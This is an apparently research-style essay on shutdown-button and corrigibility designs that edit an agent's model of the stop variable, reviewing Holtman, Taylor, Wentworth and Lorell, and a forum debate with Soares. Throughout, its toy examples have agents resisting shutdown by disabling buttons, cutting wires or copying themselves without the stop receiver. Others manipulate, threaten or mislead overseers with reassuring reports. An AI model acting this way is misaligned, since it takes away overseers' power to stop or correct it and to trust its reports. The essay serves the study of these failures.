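An agent's mistaken model could make the wrong edit appear to work. Suppose the agent believes that pressing the button turns on the light and that the light causes the halt. Then do(light = off) removes every halt from its model, and it leaves the button alone because it values that at 20 and interfering with the button at 19. The designers run a test, see the right behaviour and conclude that they found the right variable. Later the bulb burns out, overseers halt the agent anyway, and the agent corrects its model. It now values leaving the button alone at only 15, so it prefers to interfere.

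The designers could have found the mistake by unscrewing the bulb and pressing the button, or by switching on the light without pressing the button. In the records, the button press and the light always occurred together, and either test would have separated them.

### How learners come to rely on proxies

Machine learning programs that learn to drive by copying people provide a close parallel. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two such programs trained on the same drives. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and the other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded driver's actions well, but only the program without the dashboard drives well on the road. The program that sees the dashboard has learned to brake when the brake light is on, although the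 light is an effect of braking.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls this the latching problem, because the learner latches on to traces of earlier actions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) models it with a hidden common cause. A hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light, so a program can predict braking from the light without ever identifying the hazard.

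De Haan and colleagues deliberately caused the same failure in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They added the expert's previous action to what the learner could see, for example as a small number in a corner of the screen. Learners with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as learners without it, and some never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than the other learners but scored lower when they played.

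Wang and colleagues had earlier found a similar result in a realistic driving game, in an experiment that de Haan and colleagues reanalyse. A program given the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it. But it drove only a little over half as far and had about 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4, though the number of collisions varied widely.

These programs imitate experts and have no stop variable, so the experiments can't be used to estimate how often designers would choose the wrong one. But they do show that the variable that best predicts the records can still be the wrong one to act on. A designer who chooses B by how well it predicts past halts could make this mistake, because the worse Pong players also passed a test of how well they predicted recorded data.

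The remedy de Haan and colleagues propose also uses interventions. They train one network to act on any subset of its n inputs, which gives 2<sup>n</sup> candidate sets of causes. They then narrow these down by asking the expert what to do in situations where the candidates disagree, or by letting the candidates act and comparing their scores. For a stop button, the equivalent of asking the expert is to set the light by hand and see whether the agent halts. Letting the candidates act would be much worse, because the error might only show up when one of them disables the button.

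### Edit and trigger must refer to the same event

The people who write the trigger, or halting code, can also mistakenly make it read the panel light instead of the press. A press then fails to halt the agent if the bulb is dead, and a stray flash halts it when nobody has pressed anything. These failures require no planning or incentive, and would occur even in a machine with no world model.

When the edit and the halting code use different variables, the agent can also have a reason to break the connection between them. Suppose the code reads the light, the designers correctly edit the press, and the light flashes by itself in 3% of runs. In the edited model nobody presses the button, so every flash is a false alarm. Leaving the bulb in place yields 19.7. If unscrewing it lowers utility by 0.1, the agent gets 19.9 by doing so, and it unscrews the bulb. The next time overseers press the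 button, the light doesn't flash and the agent keeps working.

| Edit fixes | Halting code reads | What the agent does | What a real press does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Press | Leaves the button alone (20 against 19) | Halts the agent |
| Light | Press | Disables the button (19 against 15) | Nothing |
| Press | Light | Unscrews the bulb (19.9 against 19.7) | Nothing |
| Light | Light | Leaves the button alone (20 against 19) | Halts the agent if the bulb works |

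The edit and the halting code must therefore refer to the same event. That event must also reliably follow from what overseers do to stop the agent, which is why the last row is still a poor design. In that design, the agent has no motive to damage the bulb, but also none to replace it.

The input register is a convenient choice because the halting code can read it directly and the designers know where it is. They may be able to identify few other variables in the planning model. Holtman's test of a world model compares predicted sensor readings with real ones, but he allows that the rest of a simulated world state may be almost a black box. In such a model, a designer can find the value that arrives in the register but perhaps not the variable that represents someone pressing the button. His input-terminal agent avoids a mismatch because the edit covers the same terminal signal that the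 agent rereads at each step.

### The terminal's signal and its atoms

A signal depends on physical equipment, and an edit to the signal does not cover the equipment. In Holtman's diagrams, one set of variables represents the digital signal from the input terminal as the agent's computer receives it. The terminal's atoms belong to another set, which represents the rest of the environment. The edit removes every path to reward through the signal but leaves the paths through the atoms, so his paperclip maker can be indifferent to the signal and still take the terminal apart.

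Holtman's remedy is to give the agent a better alternative, a steady supply of scrap that is closer to the factory and takes less work to collect. If an hour's work at the terminal yields 2 units of scrap and an hour at a heap beside the factory yields 3, the agent works at the heap while it lasts. The supply needs to be steady because if the heap runs out, the terminal may become the best remaining source, and the edit gives the agent no reason to spare it.

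Designers can also penalize interference. To protect the agent's computer and its paperclip counter, Holtman surrounds them with sensors like those in a burglar alarm and subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever something sets them off. He also caps the reward for each time step, so that no plan can earn more than some total B. If the penalty is 200B, a plan with a 99% chance of getting past the sensors can gain at most B, while the 1% chance of detection lowers its expected reward by 2B. The agent therefore has no incentive to try it. The same arrangement could protect a stop button and its wire, but it depends on the agent correctly predicting what will set off the sensors.

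Holtman suggests protecting the cables that run from these sensors with an encrypted heartbeat, a regular message that shows the connection is intact. Designers could also put a heartbeat on the stop wire and have the halting code treat a missing heartbeat as a press of the stop button. An agent that cut the wire to sell the copper would then halt, even though its edited model had not predicted this. This protects overseers from a cut wire without requiring the agent to value the wire, but the agent would also halt whenever the connection failed for some other reason.

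### Two subagents and the wire between them

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A shutdown problem proposal* (2024) tries to give the agent its own motive to keep the connection working. The agent acts twice, and between the two actions the button is either pressed or not. It contains two planners, or subagents. The work subagent pursues the normal goal and plans under do(button = unpressed). The shutdown subagent pursues a goal that rewards shutting down and plans under do(button = pressed). If either subagent vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action instead, such as doing nothing.

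Each subagent is certain that the button will end up in the state it assumes, so the two make a bet. The work subagent agrees to follow the shutdown subagent's preferences if the button is pressed, and the shutdown subagent agrees to follow the work subagent's preferences if it isn't. Each expects to give up nothing, because its edited model rules out the case in which it would have to yield. Once the agent observes the real button, the subagent whose assumption was correct controls the second action, so the design needs no separate halting code.

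Until then, the veto keeps both options open. The agent cannot build a successor that pursues only the normal goal if the shutdown subagent expects this to be worse than the default action. To allow for a press at any time during a longer job, Wentworth and Lorell would add one subagent for each moment when the button could first be pressed, plus one for the case where it never is.

The interventions are essential, because two subagents with accurate forecasts would interfere with the button. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* examines an agent that chooses whatever maximises the product of the two subagents' utilities, a standard solution to bargaining problems. If this product is higher when the button is not pressed, the agent can gain by making a press less likely, even if it achieves somewhat less of its normal goal. If the product is higher when the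 button is pressed, the agent can gain by getting it pressed. The post does not present this as a refutation of Wentworth and Lorell, whose subagents each plan with the button's state fixed.

Wentworth and Lorell are least confident in their claim that the agent will not manipulate the button, partly because the agent might bet with outsiders who forecast accurately. They also leave open whether the subagents and the human operator will mean the same thing by a pressed button.

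A commenter on *A shutdown problem proposal* points out that the subagents may be certain of the button's state but not of the signal that carries it to the harness, the software that runs the agent. They might therefore tamper with the signal. If the designers intervene on the signal instead, the subagents become certain of that too. They can then copy the agent to other machines without the part that transmits the signal, because each subagent expects the signal to arrive regardless, and these copies would not respond to the real button.

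The authors reply that copying is harmless as long as the copies respect the shutdown signal. They also say the agent will change the relay only to make it more accurate. Each subagent acts as though the button will certainly be in the state it favours, so any chance of a wrong reading is bad for it.

This reply is mostly right for an intervention on the button, but each subagent benefits from preventing only one of the wire's two kinds of error. The wire can carry a stray stop signal or lose a real one. The work subagent is certain that nobody will press the button, so it loses only from stray signals and would accept a wire that carried nothing. The shutdown subagent is certain of a press, so it loses only when a real signal is lost. Suppose stray signals occur with probability 0.05 and control of the second action is worth 10 to each subagent. Cutting the wire raises the work subagent's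 expected utility by 0.5 and lowers the shutdown subagent's by 10, so the shutdown subagent vetoes it. Shielding the wire gives the work subagent the same gain without any loss to the shutdown subagent, so the shielding can go ahead.

The veto ensures only that each subagent expects to do at least as well as under the default action, counting everything in the deal, so an agreed change can still reduce accuracy. The work subagent could propose a filter that removes stray signals but loses 1% of real ones, which lowers the shutdown subagent's expected utility by 0.1, and add a concession in the first action that raises it by 0.2. Both subagents would gain from this deal, even though it makes the stop slightly less reliable. Whether such deals arise depends on the rules of negotiation, which Wentworth and Lorell leave unspecified.

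The objection succeeds when the intervention is on the signal. If equipping a copy with a receiver lowers utility by 0.1, leaving the receiver out avoids that loss in both edited models, and neither subagent expects to lose anything by doing so. The reply depends on the copies respecting the signal, but neither subagent has a reason to make sure that they can.

Wentworth and Lorell's agent therefore needs the intervention early in the chain, before every part that its copies must keep, whereas a single planner with a long job is safest with an intervention close to the halt. An early intervention still leaves the button itself unprotected. Wentworth and Lorell confirm in the same discussion that the shutdown subagent would not veto removing the button, since it expects a press whether or not there is a button. Neither subagent has a reason to keep the button, though the shutdown subagent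 has a reason to keep the wire working.

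## False beliefs that the edit itself creates

An intervention cuts the arrows into the stop variable, which removes information about the button as well as influence over it. A real stop button goes down because somebody pushes it, but an agent planning in the edited model acts as if the button's state had no connection to the person leaning over it. The edit itself causes the resulting mistakes, so they would occur even if the agent's world model were perfect before the edit.

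### Taylor's three-sided die

Jessica Taylor also found a way to produce the two edited models of her design, one with the button held up and one with it pushed down, from physical events. Before anyone can use the button, a device rolls a three-sided die, X. With a small probability ε the die lands on a, and a hidden mechanism holds the button up however hard people push. With the same probability it lands on b, and the mechanism pushes the button down by itself. The rest of the time the die lands blank and the button works normally. The agent can see whether the button goes down, but it never sees the die. Its utility is

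U = w[X = a]U<sub>N</sub> + (1 − w)[X = b]U<sub>S</sub>,

where U<sub>N</sub> scores the normal goal, U<sub>S</sub> scores shutting down and w is a weight between 0 and 1. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so when the die lands blank the agent scores nothing whatever it does. Its expected utility is roughly

ε(w E[U<sub>N</sub> | do(B = unpressed)] + (1 − w) E[U<sub>S</sub> | do(B = pressed)]).

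The do-operators are justified because nothing else influences the die, so the hidden mechanism physically carries out the intervention they represent. The factor ε multiplies everything, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

When w is one half, the agent pursues the average of its two goals until the button press. It gathers resources and delays important decisions because it will soon learn which goal to pursue. It has no reason to push the button or guard it, since physical force makes no difference in the only cases that count toward its objective.

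This agent need not believe anything false. It can know that the die nearly always lands blank and that a push then moves the button, but it scores all those cases as zero. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) proves a general version of this. For any event the agent cannot influence, an agent that acts as if the event were impossible behaves exactly like one with accurate beliefs whose reward is constant whenever the event happens. If the event is a coin landing heads, both agents will bet on tails at any odds, the first because it ignores the possibility of heads and the second because its bet makes no difference to its reward after heads. Giving the agent true beliefs therefore does not fix the problems below, as long as it still scores the same futures as zero.

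### Bets about the button

The first problem Taylor describes is that the agent accepts bets that make sense only if the button's state is independent of whether anyone tries to press it. Suppose overseers try to press the button in half of all runs, and a trader offers the agent a bet on whether the button's state matches what they do. The agent pays 2 if the two match and receives 3 if they don't, which happens when someone pushes the button and it stays up, or when it goes down without being pushed.

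Both models contain a mismatch half the time: whenever somebody pushes in the model with the button held up, and whenever nobody pushes in the model with the button pushed down. The agent therefore expects to gain 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 in either model, and it will accept the bet every time the trader offers it. If ε is 0.001, a real mismatch happens only once in a thousand runs, and the agent loses an average of 1.995 per bet.

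Wentworth and Lorell's subagents have the same weakness. The first commenter on *A shutdown problem proposal* points it out but does not consider it fatal, because an agent that accepts shutdown will probably be inefficient in some ways anyway. That answer is reasonable as long as the inefficiency loses only money.

But someone can also use a bet to influence an agent's behaviour. An example appears in the comments on *Stop button*, a 2021 forum post by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled. Somebody offers an agent $100,000 if it does something very unsafe and nobody shuts it down. If overseers would shut it down 99% of the time, an accurate planner values the offer at $1,000, while an agent that plans as if nobody will stop it values the offer at the full $100,000. The overseers' readiness to press the button therefore has no effect on the second agent's decision.

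A reply to the comment on Wentworth and Lorell's design suggests adding another subagent, a trader that bets with the unedited world model. It would not care what the agent does and would only try to make money on the agent's internal betting market. This should make the agent's odds sensible again. The reply says there is no good argument yet either way on whether the trader would also give the agent a reason to influence the button.

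The work subagent could have a reason to make a press more likely. Suppose it is certain that the button will stay up, and it can buy a contract from the trader that pays 10 if the button does stay up. The trader gives a press a probability of 0.5, so it charges 5, and the work subagent expects a profit of 5. If the agent can spend 1 to annoy its overseers until a press has a probability of 0.9, the trader's price falls to 1, and the work subagent expects a profit of 8 after subtracting the 1 spent.

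The shutdown subagent buys the opposite contract, so it profits when a press looks unlikely. Annoying the overseers would raise the price it pays from 5 to 9, a loss of 4. The work subagent would gain only 3, which is too little to compensate it. If the work subagent's contracts were twice as large, it would gain 7 and could pay the shutdown subagent to agree. The outcome depends on how much each can stake and how they bargain, neither of which the design specifies. Either way, both subagents would now care how likely a press really is, which the interventions were supposed to prevent.

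### What people do when the button fails

Taylor's second problem is that the agent prefers plans that keep people from resisting after the button fails, for instance by manipulating them psychologically. This is because the part of its utility that scores the normal goal counts only worlds in which the button stays up. In some of those worlds, people have pushed the button, found that it doesn't work and tried to stop the agent by other means (Taylor's example is bombs).

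In the example with two periods of work, suppose overseers try to press the button in half of all runs. In the model edited by do(B = unpressed), the button never goes down, and the overseers cut the power after 80% of their failed attempts, so the residual stop probability q is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the agent leaves everything alone, it expects 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 16 units. If it gives up 1 unit to guard the power supply, or to talk the overseers out of wanting a stop, it expects 9 + 10 = 19.

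The typed command discussed earlier was a real way of stopping the agent that the edit had missed, but here the edit itself creates the danger. In reality the button works, so the overseers never need to cut the power, yet the agent spends resources on preventing them from doing so. If the button does fail, the agent will already have disabled their backup. Overseers could promise not to cut the power when the button fails, which is exactly when they would need to, but Taylor considers such a promise brittle and unrealistic.

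Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference leads to safe shutdown under certain conditions. One condition is that the agent's best policy leaves the overseers vigilant, so that they still ask for a shutdown when they need one. The proof assumes this rather than deriving it from indifference. If an agent has a reason to manipulate people who discover that the shutdown button doesn't work, it may break this condition, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

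Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, simulated this kind of reaction in another version of his toy car factory. People use an input terminal to send the agent a new reward function that favours electric cars, and a correcting term compensates the agent for what it loses from the change. The software calculates this compensation by simulating a future in which the agent keeps the old reward function and ignores the terminal.

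The people in that simulated future send their update and see the factory still making petrol cars. They try the terminal again without effect. After three time steps, they conclude that something is broken, attack the factory and disable the machinery for petrol cars. The agent can delay the attack by lobbying, just as it can delay the real update.

In an earlier version of this world, without the simulated attack, the correcting term suppressed lobbying completely. With the attack, the agent lobbied against the real update at middling levels of lobbying power, where one round of lobbying delays the update by 0.4 to 0.8 of a time step. The simulated attack comes only after the update, so delaying the update also delays the attack and leaves more time to make petrol cars. No attack ever happens in the real factory, because the real terminal works.

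The agent did not lobby when its lobbying power was 0.3 or less, or when it was 1 or more. A strong lobbyist can delay the simulated attack until the end of the factory's life, so the correcting term already compensates for nearly everything the agent would lose from an update. Holtman finds this encouraging because the protection improves as the agent becomes more powerful. However, the result comes from one toy world with one kind of manipulation, and the agent must first pass through the levels between 0.3 and 1.

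In the discussion of *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, a commenter compares this to telling a robot that not moving is safe. The robot would predict that people will get confused and try to fix it. People would likewise notice and react to a terminal that does nothing. Holtman agrees that this causes the remaining incentive, and adds that it also affects agents with nothing left to learn.

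To discourage an agent from starting a fight over resources, designers could edit its planning world to give the people there powerful weapons or allies. Holtman warns that, through the same mechanism, this might make an agent with an input terminal more dangerous in reality. The people in the planning world already have a reason to attack, and better weapons give the agent more reason to keep them from getting angry.

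An agent may see people near the button as a nuisance even without a threat of attack. A commenter on *A shutdown problem proposal* predicts that both subagents would want to move the button to a guarded vault full of sensors, with no humans inside. In the subagents' models, people can't affect the button but can still cut its wires or block the camera that reads it.

### Ignoring the signs of a coming stop

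*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* describes a more general rule that Taylor and Chris Olah also worked on. The agent chooses a policy while treating the probability of a press as fixed. A policy passes if no other policy scores better at that probability and if following the policy actually produces that probability.

In the example, the agent can take four actions. It scores a point for each paperclip if the button stays up, and scores for shutting down if the button is pressed. The values in the fourth column are calculated with the probability of a press fixed at 0.5.

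| Action | Score if the button stays up | Score if it goes down | Value at a fixed probability of 0.5 | What really happens | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | 5 | Button stays up | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | Button goes down | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | 10 | 0 | 5 | Overseers press it | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | Button stays up | 9 |

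No single action is a solution. For instance, if the agent always shut down at once, the button would never be pressed, and the agent would do better to make paperclips. The only solution is to shut down at once half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. The agent then has no reason to press or destroy the button, as intended. But it expects a score of 5 and always gets 0, because it treats the press as independent of the paperclips that provoke it.

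A longer version of the game has ten steps, and people press the button once there are eight paperclips. One passing policy makes seven paperclips and shuts down in half of runs, and makes eight and shuts down in the rest. Another makes seven in half of runs and ten in the rest. In the runs where it makes ten, the agent sees the button go down and makes two more paperclips anyway. The rule assigns both policies a value of 5. Taylor looked for an alternative that would rule out the extra paperclips, but could not find one that an agent would choose to keep.

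A coin-toss example from the discussion of this rule shows what the agent ignores. The agent sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. The button is then pressed if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 6 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 4 if it isn't, and any other outcome is worth nothing. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which earns 5 on average.

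The rule fixes the probability of a press at 0.5 and ignores the coin. A paperclip then looks worth 3 and a staple 2, so the agent always makes a paperclip and earns 3 on average. One participant thought this was the desired result, since the coin matters only through the button and the agent should ignore the button. The reply was that designers also want the agent to respond to events that correlate with a stop, without trying to influence the stop itself. If people are reaching for the button, or lightning has just struck the machine, a well-built agent would start winding down safely before it does more damage.

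The planners with a fixed stop variable do no better here. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes a similar design in which the agent ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches off only once the button goes down. If the button were lying on the floor, the agent wouldn't try to avoid standing on it.

Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness. In another version of the car factory, the agent can interrupt production once to build machinery that raises its output from 10 petrol cars per time step to 16. People switch it to making electric cars right after its sixth action. When its only chance to invest came at that sixth step, the agent built the machinery and never used it, although its world model predicted the switch perfectly. Holtman compares the agent to a government agency that keeps granting solar panel subsidies until the day the policy ends, even if its staff know that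 the subsidies don't work. He sees a benefit in this, because an agency that doesn't plan around policy changes has no reason to lobby against them.

Designers could let the agent update the fixed probability as evidence comes in. A commenter on *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* likes this idea but warns that the agent might not want to keep updating. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.1 that the button will be pressed, and would raise it to 0.9 on seeing a hand reach for the button. Until it sees the hand, it plans as if hands and the button were unrelated, so it expects the change to 0.9 to be a mistake that will waste its effort. It would therefore expect to gain by rewriting itself to keep the probability at 0.1.

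### Fixing people's wishes instead

Taylor's second problem arises because the modelled people push a button that cannot move. The design in *Stop button* avoids this by intervening one step earlier, on whether people try to press it. The agent maximises

U = H<sub>try</sub> + V<sub>no try</sub>.

H scores whether the button goes down and the agent halts soon afterwards, and V scores the normal goal. The subscripts mean that H is calculated in a model where somebody tries to press the button, and V in a model where nobody does.

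This gives the agent a reason to keep the button working. Suppose a successful halt is worth 20 and the two periods of normal work together are also worth 20. Leaving the button alone is worth 20 + 20 = 40. Disabling it makes attempts to stop the agent fail and reduces the value of normal work by 1, so it is worth 0 + 19 = 19. Under do(B = unpressed), leaving the button alone was worth 20 and disabling it was worth 19. The agent also gains nothing by manipulating people, since whether they try to stop it is fixed in advance in each model.

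The plan is to train such an agent on simulated episodes (rollouts) generated by a learned world model. The designers would split this model into one part for physics and one for people. They would then reward the agent for halting in episodes where people want to press the button, and for working normally in episodes where people don't. The agent cannot tell at the start which kind of episode it is in, so it has to watch what people do.

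The post acknowledges several flaws. Somebody who wants to press the button might trip on the way, so the agent gains by monitoring people closely and pressing it for them. The agent also has no reason to connect its helpers to the button. In one scenario, people press the button and the agent halts, but its drones keep going and kill everyone, while both parts of the utility function still have high values.

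### Soares's objection

The longest objection in the comments comes from Nate Soares (So8res), first author of *Corrigibility*. He first asked whether the agent might lock the doors if people wanted to stop it for ordinary reasons, such as seeing it build something dangerous, because nobody had artificially set their wishes. The reply was that the training episodes include whatever alarming things the agent does. If it builds something dangerous and the simulated people then try to stop it, training penalises it for locking them out. Setting people's wishes to what they already are changes nothing, so a real wish to stop the agent looks the same as a simulated one.

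Soares then described an agent that starts every episode by frightening people. If they don't try to press the button, the agent knows they never will in that episode, and it can stop preparing for shutdown. Such an agent might score well in training.

In reply, tailcalled conceded that the post was wrong to suggest letting the simulated people behave naturally for a while before fixing their wishes. That would let the agent influence them, so their wishes have to be fixed throughout, possibly with a switch from not wanting to stop the agent to wanting to stop it. Soares thought that an agent would still gain by finding out sooner which kind of episode it was in. tailcalled answered that people who want to press an accessible button will simply press it, and that frightened people might hide what they want.

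Soares eventually restated the idea in a form he couldn't quickly find a flaw in. In this version, the agent is certain that people's desire to stop it changes randomly over time and that its actions cannot affect that desire. Its score depends on halting if the desire ever passes a threshold, and on its normal goal otherwise. Soares accepted that such an agent would see no benefit in manipulating people about the button or in hiding that its aims conflict with theirs, but he did not accept that the proposed training would produce such an agent.

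His argument starts from the fact that during training, people's wishes never depend on what the agent does. Both sides accept this, because it is how the method removes the incentive to manipulate.

The next premise is that a capable agent will notice the edit. Everything else in its experience follows ordinary cause and effect, so it should conclude that some strange force is acting on people's brains. When it meets real people, who are alarmed by alarming actions, it can tell that the force is gone. According to tailcalled, however, a network trained on data that break a general rule every time will just learn an exception to the rule. Training also did not reward the agent for learning to test people, so it should not produce that habit.

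Soares answered that abilities learned for one purpose get used for others. Evolution never selected humans for inventing condoms, but it did select for general problem-solving and a liking for sex. An agent that learns to understand its situation because this helps it make paperclips can also work out what its overseers are doing. Soares's position seems stronger, especially as current language models often recognise when they are being tested. His argument doesn't prove that every trained agent would notice, and tailcalled was right that nobody had shown that.

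The last premise is that once the agent notices the error, its behaviour in training no longer predicts what it will do. Its utility function covers only people whose wishes are fixed one way or the other, and real people's wishes are not fixed. Soares imagines the agent defending itself against shutdown while it waits for the strange force to come back.

Tailcalled conceded more on this point than on any other, after first replying that real situations might still be fairly probable under the training distribution. The example of a biased coin showed why this was no defence. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of thirty flips is all heads, yet anyone who estimates the bias from that sequence will conclude that the coin never lands tails. A method can therefore do well on nearly all its training data and still fail badly on a case that is likely under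 the training distribution.

A follow-up post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, limits the concession to uses beyond a stop button. A stop takes one bit of information. If people turn against the agent and it halts promptly, it sees very little of their reaction and may never learn that their wishes depend on its behaviour.

The post accepts the objection for other kinds of control, which require continual feedback. In its example, an agent orders food for a meetup. In training, people say what they want at random times, so the agent learns to treat their remarks as evidence of a hidden preference it should satisfy. In reality, people object right after the agent suggests something.

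Suppose that during training, an objection follows an agent's suggestion by chance one time in ten. Six in a row then happen about one time in a million. An agent that stops trusting people's remarks after the sixth loses almost nothing in training, so training barely discourages this. At a real meetup, six suggestions in a row might be followed by objections within the hour. The agent would conclude that its own suggestions cause the objections and that the objections are therefore no evidence of what people want, so it would ignore them.

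The defence of the stop button depends on the agent learning little about its overseers before they press it. That might be true during a short task, but over weeks of work people will question the agent's plans, complain and change their minds many times without pressing the button. Each exchange gives the agent more evidence that what it does affects what they want.

An explicit planner is less exposed to this problem because its software reapplies the edit at every time step, regardless of what the agent has learned about its overseers. A trained policy has no such step, so any false assumption it relies on is stored with everything else it has learned, and later evidence can override it.

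Later, tailcalled tried a repair that keeps the simulated people closer to real ones. It scores the agent on how well people control it in two conditions, one where its behaviour leads them to want to stop it and one where it doesn't. An agent that seized the button and openly mass-produced paperclips would do badly in the second condition because of how that condition is scored. The agent has to imagine why people watching this would not want to stop it, and the best explanation tailcalled could think of was something like a black hole swallowing the Earth.

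## Influence on overseers by routes the edit does not cover

Overseers usually decide whether to stop an agent based partly on what it tells them. Suppose the agent with two periods of work sends them a report after the first period. They press the button with probability 0.5 if the report is candid and 0.1 if it is reassuring. An ordinary planner expects 15 from the candid report and 19 from the reassuring one, so it reassures them. An agent that plans under do(B = unpressed) expects 20 from either report, so it gains nothing by reassuring them.

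The agent may still reassure its overseers despite the edit. Their confidence may help it achieve a goal unrelated to the shutdown button, or may rise as a side effect of something else it does. Training can also favour reassuring reports in a program that has no model of its overseers.

### Influence the agent seeks

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent causes an outcome intentionally only if the outcome helps it gain utility. Editing the stop variable removes the agent's motive to cause an outcome only where the utility comes through that variable.

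Suppose confident overseers also give the agent extra computing time, worth 3 in the second period. In the edited model, the reassuring report is now worth 23 and the candid one 20. The agent sends the reassuring report to get the computing time, and the probability of a press falls from 0.5 to 0.1, although the agent places no value on that reduction.

Holtman's safety-interlock agent has no direct incentive to prevent a press of the stop button, but its goal can give it an indirect one. In Holtman's example, an agent rewarded for paperclips may consider threatening to kill everyone unless they help make paperclips. A world model that represents people's minds accurately will predict that the threat works better if the agent first blocks access to the button. The button does nothing in the planning world, but the people modelled there believe it works, which makes them more willing to refuse.

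For instance, suppose the agent threatens people to make them work for it, and their labour would add 8 to its utility. The threat succeeds 10% of the time if they can reach the button and 60% of the time if they can't, and blocking access subtracts 1 from the agent's utility. Threatening people without blocking the button then gains the agent 0.8 on average, while blocking it first gains 3.8. This gain comes through people's beliefs and labour, so neither do(B = unpressed) nor Holtman's own edit removes it.

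Holtman advises overseers to watch for this move and press the button before the agent can block it. If the planning world predicts that they will always press it in time, the agent has no reason to try to control the button. It might still begin making threats, because in the planning world a press doesn't halt it, though a real press would.

Holtman's limit on expected reward might also help. If the planned coercion is almost certain to succeed, the reward expected from it may exceed the limit and halt the agent before it takes the first step. But a plan with a moderate chance of success could stay below the limit, and he accepts that the agent would then be unsafe.

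### Influence as a side effect

An agent can also mislead its overseers when it gains nothing from misleading them. Suppose a candid report takes effort that lowers utility by 0.5, while a short report that omits the problems takes none. The agent's utility under do(B = unpressed) is 20 with the short report and 19.5 with the candid one. The agent therefore sends the short report, and its overseers have less reason to press the button because they know less.

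Carey calls an agent's tendency to influence something an impact incentive, whether the influence is a means to utility or only a side effect. Removing the instrumental control incentives leaves the short report as attractive to the agent as before. Taylor's design has a similar weakness. Carey and Everitt note that it doesn't give the agent an incentive to inform people properly. Poorly informed overseers can still be sure of stopping a harmful agent, for example by stopping it every time, but better information would let them do so with fewer stops.

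Removing an incentive can still make a large difference. Holtman, in a comment on a post about recommender systems, imagines one that suggests up to five posts, one at a time, and stops when the user doesn't click. The user clicks on a suggested post about cats half the time. They click on a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but if they do, they become interested in pandas and click on every later panda post. Planning five panda posts earns 2 clicks on average, and planning five cat posts earns about 0.97. If the designers hold the user's opinion of pandas at its original value in the system's model, the panda posts appear to earn only 0.66 clicks, so the system suggests cats. But if every available post changed people's opinions, the system would still change them.

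### The matchmaking game

*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), the post that Holtman was commenting on, contains a counterexample to this kind of edit. In it, a program chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game, and its goal is to get players to spend money. A patented technique is to match a new player with a more skilled opponent who carries an expensive item. The new player loses, concludes that the item decided the match, and buys it.

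To stop the program from manipulating how players rank the items, the designers have it predict what a player would buy after the match if their ranking had not changed. The choice of opponent affects the purchase through two variables, the player's ranking of the items and their knowledge of how to play. The edit resets the ranking but keeps any change the match made to the player's knowledge.

In the first version of the game, the program chooses between two equally skilled opponents, one with a longsword and one with a "Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword Of Doom". The swords are equally good, and new players know this. Losing to either opponent teaches them that a sword is useful, but losing to the flashy sword also makes them overrate it. If the longsword costs 5 and the flashy sword 20, an unedited program expects to earn 20 by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword. With the ranking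 reset, the program predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword after either match. It therefore expects to earn 5 either way and has no reason to prefer the manipulative match, though the edit does not forbid it.

The second version replaces the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace, which players have to use differently. Losing to the mace now changes a player's ranking and begins to teach them how to fight with one.

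| Match | Player's ranking | Player's knowledge | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the longsword | Original | Swords | Longsword, 5 |
| Against the mace | Mace overrated | Maces | Mace, 20 |
| Against the mace, with the ranking reset | Original | Maces | Never observed |

The program's records fit two explanations equally well. If the player's ranking determines what they buy, resetting it lowers the expected price to 5, and the edit works. If their knowledge of maces determines what they buy, that knowledge acts as a proxy for a high opinion of maces. The mace then still earns 20 after the reset, and the program chooses the same opponents as it would without the edit.

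A program with plenty of data and a flexible model might estimate the missing case from rare players. Armstrong and Gorman give the example of an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger but buys the mace for its looks. The program would then choose opponents for everyone based on how this artist behaves.

### What the counterexample shows about the edit

Everitt, replying to the post, agreed that the agent may still affect a variable as a side effect even when it has no control incentive on it. He explained that the criterion identifies the agent's instrumental goals, and that he and his co-authors had added "instrumental" to the term to make this clear. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because if the two variables carry information about each other, the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected one.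 Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties here.

Everitt is right that, by definition, the program has no instrumental incentive to change the ranking in the second version of the game, because the edited diagram has no path from the ranking to the predicted purchase. But Armstrong's answer matters more to a designer, because players end up with the same false beliefs and spend the same money as they would if the program had that incentive.

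Whether the program has made a modelling error depends on what makes players buy the mace. If they buy it because of what they know about maces, the program's model is correct and the change in their ranking is a true side effect. If they buy it because of their ranking, the model has the wrong variable as the cause, and the edit fails for the same reason as an edit to a warning light that the designers have mistaken for the stop signal. The designers could test this by matching some players with a mace-wielder who fights clumsily and loses, which would teach those players about maces without making them overrate the weapon.

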